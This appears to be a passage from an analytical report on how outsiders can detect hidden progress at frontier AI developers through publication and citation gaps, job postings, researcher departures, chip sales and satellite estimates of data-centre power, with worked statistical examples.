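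With DES, outsiders did notice something missing but drew the wrong conclusion. The government had published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a secret weakness. Coppersmith, who helped design DES and naturally wanted to defend it, said the team had kept its reasons secret because of DES's hidden strengths. Others could check part of his claim. Researchers had already worked out several of the design rules by studying the published tables. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, then set out that attack in full, and DES resisted it far better than a design with random tables would have. As with SMIC's chips, anyone could examine the product, but outsiders took more than a decade to read it correctly because they did not know what to look for.

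### The secrets that never came out

These cases are a biased sample, because people know only about the secrets that came out. Ellis explained that the agencies normally release a secret only once keeping it brings no further benefit. A method that still gives its owners an advantage would not be in the table. Gross found two wartime patent applications on cryptography that stayed secret until 2000, about 55 years after nearly all the others had come out, and more may still be secret.

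The bias also works in the other direction. A secret lead of a few weeks seldom makes a good story, so historians probably record fewer short leads than there were. Flerov's letter became famous because there was an American bomb, while anyone who noticed a gap in publications on some other subject and warned of a weapon that did not exist has probably been forgotten. The record therefore cannot show how often inferences from silence are right. The 16-year lead on differential cryptanalysis shows that a research team can stay ahead for that long, but it is weak evidence of how long leads usually last.

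## How much can gaps in publications and citations reveal?

Flerov noticed the missing fission papers because physicists had been publishing so many. Frontier developers still publish a good deal, so an outsider looking for a gap must first work out how many papers to expect. Estimates of the share of AI research that comes from companies range from under 3% to more than a third, which makes them hard to use as a starting point.

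### What the published counts measure

A paper can count as industry research because all its authors work for companies, because at least one does, or because it acknowledges company funding. The choice of definition can change industry's share of papers tenfold. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on language processing. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of them, but all authors did in only 2.68%. The larger figure is an average over 25 years. The yearly share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

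Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted papers filed under artificial intelligence on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Papers written entirely by company staff rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, but the total grew just as fast, so their share was 5.8% in both years. The researchers could not identify the authors' employers for about a third of the papers. For each year, they checked 50 of these papers by hand and adjusted the totals accordingly. In the adjusted figures, industry's output doubled between 2023 and 2024. Judging by the growth rates, this jump rests on finding seven industry papers in the 2024 sample and three in the 2023 sample, a difference that chance could easily produce.

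With the same adjustment, about 36% of the papers had at least one company author in both 2021 and 2025. That is close to the recent figure for language processing, so the two studies' results agree when measured the same way.

Studies of the big general conferences find a decline in company involvement in papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers at ten leading conferences. The share that thanked a company for funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of papers with a company author at five conferences has dropped since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) found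 that the share written jointly by companies and universities at AAAI and IJCAI peaked around 2020.

Companies could have published more papers each year even as their share fell, because the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies also moved papers elsewhere, and point out that the reports on Meta's LLaMA model and OpenAI's GPT-4 never went through a conference. Their count omits NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because their database did not cover it, and it misses company staff who did not thank their own employer. Taken together, the studies suggest that companies' share of papers at the main conferences has fallen slightly since about 2020, while their share of preprints has hardly changed.

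### Why the totals say little about frontier developers

Most industry papers come from companies other than those whose secrets outsiders most want to know. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's count of joint papers from 2010 to 2023, Microsoft Research Asia had 612 and the Chinese company Alibaba had 544, while Google had 57. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the top ten. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral mostly publish through their own channels. A July 2026 preprint on private AI companies valued at over $1 billion gives its conclusion in its title, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. If a company averages one conference paper a year, it has a 37% chance of publishing none in a given year by luck alone, so one year without a paper cannot reveal a change of policy.

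A company's name on a paper is also weak evidence that the company did the research. In AI the first author has usually done most of the writing, and Yamauchi and Katsurai found that about 80% of the joint papers had a first author from a university. A company could stop publishing its own research and still appear on dozens of papers through the professors and students it works with. Counting only papers whose first author is an employee avoids this problem, though it excludes some work that the company paid for and shaped.

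The papers that companies do publish have become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that from 2018 onwards, papers with a company author were more likely than purely academic ones to include details such as code and data. They suggest that companies now publish mainly research that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, so they lose little by sharing the code. An outsider who judged openness by the detail in published papers would therefore see an improvement, even if companies were withholding more research.

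### How many papers to expect from one team

Suppose a team at an AI company has averaged 12 papers a year and this year publishes three. If papers appear independently of one another at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* papers is

*P*(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

where *m* is the expected number. With *m* = 12, adding up the probabilities of zero, one, two and three papers gives about 0.2%. That looks like strong evidence that something has changed. But if the whole industry has halved its output, the outsider should have expected six papers, and the probability of three or fewer is about 15%.

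The table adds two more baselines. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio, assuming that a team hiding its best work would still average two papers a year, and so would publish three or fewer in 86% of years.

| What the outsider assumes would have happened anyway | Expected papers | Chance of three or fewer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 0.2% | About 370 |
| Industry output down by a quarter | 9 | 2% | About 40 |
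| Industry output halved | 6 | 15% | About 6 |
| Industry output halved, and a third of the team moved to product work | 4 | 43% | About 2 |

The same three papers are nearly conclusive evidence in the first row and almost worthless as evidence in the last. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the baseline, because the calculation is easy.

The Poisson formula also makes low paper counts look more surprising than they are, because papers seldom appear independently. One project often produces several papers, and conference deadlines bunch them together. If the team's 12 papers normally come from four projects with three papers each, then a drop to three papers means one project instead of four. The chance of one project or none is 9%, even with no change in the industry.

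An outsider who watches many teams will also see some gaps that occur by chance. Among 400 teams that are hiding nothing and still average 12 papers a year, about one will publish three or fewer in a given year. If the industry's average has halved to six without the outsider noticing, about 60 will.

There is good reason to assume some general decline. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an industry that withholds key information. The size of the decline is less clear. The industry-funded share of conference papers fell from 11% to 9%, a drop of about a fifth, which is nearer the table's second row than its third. But that drop ended in 2022, before the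 change in attitudes that Semafor described.

An outsider can estimate how many papers a team would be expected to publish by multiplying its old average by the proportional change in its rivals' output. But if every developer stopped publishing on pretraining in the same year, each would look normal beside the others, and the comparison would miss any withholding. University papers on the same subject provide a second comparison, although few universities can afford large pretraining experiments, and their papers may become rarer for that reason alone.

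### Following named authors

An outsider can also follow individual researchers after they join a company. The outsider lists the people who joined in a given year, collects their earlier papers, and extends each person's publication trend from before the move to predict what they would have published without it. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) uses this method for academics who changed university. Their output after the move stayed within about 5% of the prediction. Changing jobs therefore seems to have little effect on how much a researcher publishes, and a large drop after joining a company probably has more to do with the new employer than with the move itself.

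Such drops are normal, however. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, finds that those who move to industry publish less and patent more. So if a researcher publishes little or nothing after joining a frontier developer, that is little evidence of anything beyond the move itself. A better comparison is with colleagues who joined the same company at about the same time. If nine of ten new recruits publish a third as much as before and the tenth publishes nothing, the tenth may be doing more sensitive work or may have become a manager.

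*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that the papers recruits publish after the move tend to be less novel and have less impact than their earlier work. Withholding would explain this, since a company would keep its most original results to itself. Another explanation is that companies hire people who have just done something remarkable. Most people do not repeat their best work, so some decline would follow even if the company published everything. The study also found that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to move, which makes this explanation more plausible.

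Long author lists can also hide gaps in a researcher's publications. Google's technical reports on Gemini each name more than a thousand people, so a researcher who has published nothing of substance for two years can still have a recent paper. The outsider should leave such reports out, or count only papers on which the person is among the first few authors.

### Following a topic that goes quiet

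Tracking a subject takes more judgement than tracking a person, because the outsider has to decide which papers belong to it, and a company may continue the same work under a new name. With a list of papers, the outsider can check first whether the company's papers on the subject have become rarer while its other papers have not, and then whether other groups are still publishing on it.

Many topics produce only a few papers a year at any one company, so an outsider may have to wait a long time before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a gap. If papers appear independently, the chance of seeing none falls below 5% only when at least three were expected. That takes nine months for a company that usually publishes four papers a year on a topic, and 18 months for one that publishes two. The last papers before the gap also describe work done months earlier, so the company may have decided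 to withhold research well before the gap begins.

Counting papers would not have revealed that IBM was withholding research on copper wiring, because IBM published more on the subject than anyone else while it kept its plating process secret. Outsiders would have had to notice that the papers left out that step.

### Following citations

Researchers who extend their own work normally cite it. An outsider can therefore pick a method a company published and compare how often the company's later papers and other groups' papers cite it. If other groups keep building on the method while its inventors never mention it again, the inventors have either dropped it or continued in private.

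A company's citations need to be compared with those of other groups, because most papers soon stop being cited much. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers most often cite work published two years earlier, and that citations drop steeply for anything older. Industry-funded papers cite slightly newer work than papers without outside funding, with an average age of about 4.8 years against 5.0, and the typical age of cited work fell between 2018 and 2022. A company that no longer cites its own four-year-old paper may just be citing newer work, as the rest of the field does.

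Even with the right comparison, the test needs more papers than most companies publish. Suppose 5% of outside papers in a specialised area cite the method, and the company publishes 40 papers in that area. If its researchers cited the method as often as outsiders do, about two of the 40 papers would be expected to cite it, and there would be a 14% chance that none did. With 100 papers, that chance falls below 1%, but few companies publish that many in one specialised area. Inventors usually cite their own work more than others do, so finding no citations would be somewhat more surprising than these figures suggest.

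A citation gap also cannot show whether the method succeeded. A team may stop citing its method because it failed in larger models. The team has a reason to hide that failure too, since rivals will keep using compute on a method that doesn't work, much as university researchers kept working on the vapour method that IBM had abandoned.

### When silence carries information

Most gaps have an ordinary explanation, and outsiders can check some of these explanations. A team that has moved to product work will stop writing papers, but its members may appear in the credits of a new product or system card. Company researchers may also care less about papers. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, argues that academics tend to write code to publish a paper, whereas in industry the code itself earns credit and money. Companies also publish some research as blog posts and reports on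 their websites instead of as papers, so a count limited to conferences will show a gap even when a company is still publishing.

An embargo causes a more distinctive pattern, a temporary drop in publications. If a company delays every paper by six months, a team that writes 12 papers a year will publish about six in the first year and 12 in each year after that. A fixed embargo therefore cannot explain a lasting fall. But a selective embargo such as DeepMind's would pause publication on only some topics for six months, whether or not the company had found anything important.

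One person's departure can also end a line of papers. If the researcher keeps publishing on the topic at a new employer, the old employer's papers probably stopped because it lost its expert. If the researcher stays and stops publishing on that topic but continues on others, the gap is stronger evidence of withholding.

A drop in a company's publications is most informative when it is sudden, limited to one topic and not shared by rivals. Suppose a company usually publishes 12 papers a year on one topic and 40 on others, and the next year it publishes two and 39, while rivals publish as much on the topic as before. A general ban on publishing would have cut both numbers. If interest in the topic had faded, rivals would have published less too, and the decline would probably have taken several years. The remaining explanations are a valuable, failed or embarrassing result, a selective embargo,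 or a reorganisation of the team. An outsider has good reason to look more closely at the company's work on the topic, but no reason yet to think the company is ahead.

Dropping even one of the three conditions can mislead. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted 137 joint papers from Alibaba at the two conferences they studied in 2021 and 61 in 2023. If the expected number were still 137, the Poisson probability of 61 or fewer would be less than one in a billion. Microsoft Research Asia rose from 79 to 101 over the same period, so the fall was both sudden and not shared by Alibaba's main rival. Yet in 2023 Alibaba also began releasing the weights of its Qwen language models for anyone to download. It published fewer papers just as it was becoming more open in a way that mattered more, and outsiders could not have distinguished this from secrecy by counting papers on all topics.

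These tests are also slow compared with model development. A team that averages 12 papers a year and is hiding nothing would still have a 37% chance of publishing none in the 30 days that Claude Mythos stayed hidden. Publication records are better suited to finding a subject that a company stopped publishing on at least a year ago than to finding a new model.

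## What can hiring and departures reveal?

A company that stops publishing on a subject may still have to advertise for people to work on it. Applicants need to know what skills the company wants, so a job posting often contains details the company would leave out of a press release. When researchers change employers, their public profiles usually show where they went.

### What American companies advertise

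In early March 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) found that over a year, the share of open roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's.

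Research jobs can make up a small share of a company's listings even if the company isn't cutting back on research. If a company advertises 40 research jobs out of 200 one year and 48 out of 600 the next, the research share falls from 20% to 8%, but the number of research jobs advertised rises by a fifth. OpenAI's 21 chip development roles made up 3% of its listings, so it had roughly 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research.

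The job postings were more useful as evidence of particular projects. Anthropic had no chip roles, but it was hiring engineers to oversee outside firms' data centre designs and lawyers to negotiate the contracts. It also wanted people to build simulated environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning, including very realistic ones for long tasks. A rival could learn what kind of training Anthropic was investing in, but not whether it worked.

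OpenAI also had 15 open roles for a consumer device that it had not shown publicly. One involved camera software for a portable, battery-powered product, another involved running AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned a custom chip. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that OpenAI was building something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip.

### What Chinese companies advertise

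*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Outsiders particularly want to know whether such companies still depend on American chips. In one listing, ByteDance asked for expertise in CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which is strong evidence that it uses Nvidia chips to run its models. In another, it favoured applicants who knew the Chinese Ascend and Cambricon chips.

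These listings cannot show how many chips of each kind a company has. Wu and colleagues guessed that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. They also looked for signs that companies were renting computing power abroad, a way around American export controls, and found none. This is only weak evidence that companies weren't doing it, since they would have good reason not to mention it in a job advert.

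For sales, Wu and colleagues could compare the job postings with financial reports. MiniMax advertised jobs in San Francisco, London, Tokyo and many other foreign cities, and it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China. Z.ai, whose hiring was less international, earned 9.8% abroad.

### Why postings are not staff

A job posting is evidence of what a company intends, but it may be weak evidence of whom the company employs. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. Some employers advertise jobs they are not hiring for, as applicants in technology and media told Bernard for *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real*.

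Other listings invite applications on an ongoing basis. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* listed an OpenAI safety research role that had been open for 3.2 years and an alignment research role open for two. The number of postings per hire can also change over time. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that it rose 264% in a year, so a company could advertise far more jobs without hiring more people.

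Companies also hire without advertising, especially for senior roles. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Google's Gemini project, joined OpenAI in June 2026, probably without applying through a job listing. A secret project that needs ten well-known specialists could recruit all of them without posting a job.

The company also chooses the wording of its job ads. Anthropic advertises for experts in particular catastrophic risks, and its spokesperson told Axios that the job titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates (*Help wanted*, 2026). A company with something to hide could choose vaguer titles and explain the work at the interview. It could even post misleading titles, which would cost much less than IBM's decision to put its copper project near Intel.

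### What a daily archive adds

In a single snapshot of job postings, a three-year-old listing counts the same as one from yesterday. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, most recently updated on 25 November 2026. With it, outsiders can count new listings separately, see when a company changes the wording of a listing, and find roles that were listed for only a few days. After a company announces a product, they can also check which roles it had advertised beforehand.

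Outsiders could use the archive to estimate a base rate, meaning how often clusters of unusual listings lead to a new product. If ten clusters appear in a year and three lead to one, a reasonable starting estimate for the next cluster is about 30%, even if its details make a persuasive story. Without an archive, people mostly remember the three that led to products. The archive covers only two companies, though, and will need several years of records before such a rate means much.

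### Did the inferences hold up?

OpenAI's device is the best test so far. In July, *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the device was a speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. The camera and battery fit what Denain and Hutcheson had inferred in March. OpenAI had not released the device by then, so their inference could be checked only against a news report.

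Outsiders already knew about the device project from other sources. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was buying the hardware startup of Jony Ive, a former Apple designer, for $6.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). In February 2026, before Epoch collected its data, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report of a speaker with a camera. The postings added some technical detail but did not reveal that the device was a speaker.

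The absence of chip roles at Anthropic is harder to judge. The Information, which published Bernard's article, has reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. If the talks began after March, the postings were an accurate guide at the time. If the talks were already under way, there was no sign of them in the postings, perhaps because a company can discuss a chip with a manufacturer before it hires anyone to design one.

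### Departures from Google DeepMind

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical people work. Zeki used public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. The ratios for 2025 were three at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

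These ratios of hires to departures depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. If one grows by 150%, it must hire 160 people, so its ratio is 16. If the other grows by 20%, it hires 30 and its ratio is 3, though its staff are no more likely to leave. DeepMind is older and larger than Anthropic, so some of the difference between their ratios has nothing to do with morale.

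Zeki also reported a net loss of language model specialists at DeepMind, because they made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But with two joiners for each leaver, DeepMind would have hired about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost. It would have had a net loss only if it had hired fewer than about 1.2 people per leaver.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's difficulties coincided with its stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules had weakened one of its main attractions. This is plausible, since scientists told the Financial Times in 2025 that some colleagues had left over the rules. But current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for departures, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went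 public. Some also disliked the shift from open-ended science to Gemini.

Where people went suggests that the publication rules were not the main cause of the departures. At least 39% of those who left went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which publish little about how they train their models, so this group is unlikely to have moved mainly for the freedom to publish. Quarterly figures from before and after the rules changed would test this better than Zeki's figures for the start and end of the period, especially if outsiders could compare teams affected by the rules with unaffected teams.

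Departures can also show where expertise is moving. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers followed. An outsider could reasonably expect Anthropic to do more work on biology, but could not tell whether it had already made progress there.

### How paid leave slows the spread of secrets

DeepMind tries to limit what departing employees can pass on by using non-compete clauses, which forbid them from working for a rival for a set time. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), the clauses have kept some staff, particularly those on Gemini, away from rivals for months, and some senior researchers faced a full year of paid "garden leave". Google said that it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

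During a year of leave, much of what a researcher knows can go out of date. Leave can also change whether a company publishes a result. In the earlier invented example, a company published a method that rivals would find in five months but withheld one they would find in nine. If rivals would learn of a method only by hiring a researcher who departs in month five, six months of leave would delay them until month 11, and the company would do better to keep the method secret.

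Noncompete clauses have limited reach. Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, allows them if a court considers them reasonable. California does not enforce them, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements signed elsewhere. Some British researchers were considering moving to California. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of job postings at the leading American developers were in San Francisco, so most of their new staff can join a competitor as soon as they leave.

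Leave between jobs also makes departures harder to date. If someone stops work in January and joins a rival the following January, public records may not show the departure until they join the rival. A jump in recorded departures could therefore reflect something that happened at the company a year earlier.

### Fewer new researchers, more research

If AI systems were doing much of a company's research, the company could produce more results while hiring fewer people. Outsiders might therefore watch for research hiring that falls while output rises, as a sign of AI R&D acceleration.

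Part of this pattern has appeared at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's internal records. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, reports that between early 2025 and mid-2026 juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. About a third of managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI. Yet the company had tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring was still growing, so it probably employed more junior technical staff than before.

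Engineers were each submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The study also compared 192 engineers who had begun using AI agents regularly with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters wrote much more code after they started. Their colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code people wrote. But engineers chose when to start using agents, and some may have started just when they had a lot of code to write.

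Anthropic did not release the data behind its report on AI and hiring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) recounts that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the company's motives and framing ahead of an expected share sale. The researchers' doubt is reasonable, since an account of soaring productivity appeals to investors, but it does not identify an error in the figures.

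OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The Korean summary gives a ratio of 19 for Anthropic's research staff. The companies measured agent time differently, and an hour of an agent's time may produce very little, so these ratios do not mean that Anthropic has automated six times as much.

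Anyone tracking Anthropic's job postings could have seen part of its change early. Postings for junior staff fell particularly sharply from December 2025, ten months before it published the study. But outsiders would have had trouble explaining the fall, because Anthropic might simply have wanted more experienced people. Its co-founder Jack Clark gave that reason in an interview that The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* covers, although he attributed the preference to AI letting one experienced researcher do work that once needed a team.

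More compute could also raise output without any help from AI. OpenAI's experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its compute had grown significantly too. A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters:

*output* = *A* × *staff*ᵃ × *compute*¹⁻ᵃ

Here *a* is the importance of staff relative to compute, and *A* covers everything else, including help from AI. Suppose a company's research staff grow by 20%, its compute grows fourfold and its output doubles. If *a* is 0.5, staff and compute alone would multiply output by 2.2, so help from AI is not needed to explain the doubling. If *a* is 0.7, they would multiply it by 1.7, so *A* must have risen by about 16%. Outsiders know neither *a* nor how much compute goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, but much of that compute serves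 customers.

Each explanation should leave a different pattern in the staffing data:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| AI does part of the research | Companies leave some departing researchers unreplaced, and output rises most in teams that use agents heavily |
| Each researcher has more compute | Output rises mainly in work that needs many chips |
| The company prefers experienced people | Junior hiring falls, while average pay rises and total research staff may keep growing |
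| Earlier hiring is paying off | Output rises a year or two after a jump in research staff |
| The company recruits privately | Research postings fall, but the number of researchers in public profiles keeps rising |
| Sales are growing faster | Research falls as a share of postings but not in number |

Outsiders can already roughly check the last two rows. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022, so neither company has replaced its researchers, although an average over several years could hide a recent slowdown. To check the other rows, outsiders would need quarterly counts of researchers hired, lost and replaced, by seniority and team, along with the compute each team received.

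The effects of AI help and extra compute would still be hard to separate, because agents run on compute. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day. The most useful comparison would come from weeks when researchers lost access to their best agents but kept their chips. Only the company, or an evaluator with access to its internal data, could make that comparison. METR, one such evaluator, judged that AI probably accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

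## What can chips, data centres and spending reveal?

Chips are harder to hide than papers because they come from a few suppliers, cost billions of dollars and fill buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much compute a developer has even if it publishes nothing about its methods. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Peter Gostev, who follows AI capabilities at the ranking company Arena AI, advising people to watch compute because "any new capability breakthrough probably came from throwing more compute at it". If Gostev is right, outsiders could anticipate hidden progress by counting chips. But counting chips is much easier than finding out who is using them, or for what.

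### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI, which collected the job postings, also publishes the most detailed public estimates of who owns AI chips. According to its *FAQ*, the method starts with worldwide sales. Nvidia and other sellers report their revenue every quarter and tell investors which products are selling. Epoch AI combines these reports with analysts' estimates and news of large orders to work out how many chips of each kind sellers have delivered, and to whom. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was about 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster.

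Because chips differ so much in speed, the group counts them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that can do 2.5 times as many operations a second counts as 2.5 H100s.

By the end of 2025, sellers had delivered about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to named companies. Another 1.1 million had gone to China, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller firms and unknown buyers.

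These figures count chips by owner, who is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. An outsider could know exactly how many chips Amazon owns without knowing how many of them Anthropic uses.

### Finding and measuring a data centre

To connect chips to a place, outsiders look for buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps:

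1. Find the site through company announcements, local news, other databases or a search of satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers found a large area of cleared land there and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
2. Confirm that it is an AI data centre. Warehouses look similar from above, but they do not have large cooling units outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
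3. Follow construction. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and add the roofs.
4. Estimate the power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.
5. Infer which chips are inside from what the owner was buying about three months earlier, and divide the power by what each chip needs.

The fourth step uses a simple formula:

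*IT power* = *capacity of one cooling unit* × *number of units* / *cooling overhead*

IT power is the electricity that the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, an aerial image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The group estimated the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A permit for the building listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

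Most estimates are less exact. Where the researchers could check the model against another figure, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. They had adjusted the model to fit those cases, so it may do worse on new ones. They expect to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. The estimates also depend on identifying equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

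Permits and power records provide a check. In the United States, diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit that lists their number and power. Grid operators publish some requests for large new connections. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the group settled on 147 MW. The group's figures are public, but the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Rival developers can therefore buy information that most other outsiders don't have.

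The share of the world's AI compute that the public can trace to known buildings has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025, which held about 15% of the total. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% across 86 sites. On 3 December, Epoch AI's estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates the share by adding up the compute at every site it covers and dividing by its estimate of the world's running total, so errors in either number affect the result.

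In late 2025, outsiders could identify the owners of about 78% of AI chips but the buildings housing only about 15%. Most of this gap had causes other than concealment. The researchers started with the largest new American sites and still mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024. Smaller sites attract less news, many local governments do not post permits online, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

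### How much compute each developer uses

Estimating how much compute one developer uses takes more guesswork, since developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
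| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's total, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's memo, reported spending and known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's total, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own known data centres |

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, because it mostly used two large sites that outsiders had studied closely. For DeepMind and for Meta's lab, the top of the range is more than 2.5 times the bottom. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other uses, which for Google include serving cloud customers.

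OpenAI said publicly that its capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the price of renting a chip. The two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million chips for the end of 2025. The estimates for 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000, so the close match in 2025 may be partly luck.

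The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity is conflicting. An OpenAI memo to investors put it at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if it paid less for the custom chips it rents from Amazon and Google. Satellite images helped show that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which makes an Anthropic total above one million believable.

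### From a building to a training run

An outsider who knows a site's power can work out the largest training run it could host:

*operations* = *chips* × *operations per second* × *utilisation* × *seconds*

A site with 100 MW for its computers can power about 71,000 H100s, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so 35% utilisation is a reasonable guess. At that rate, the site would do about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

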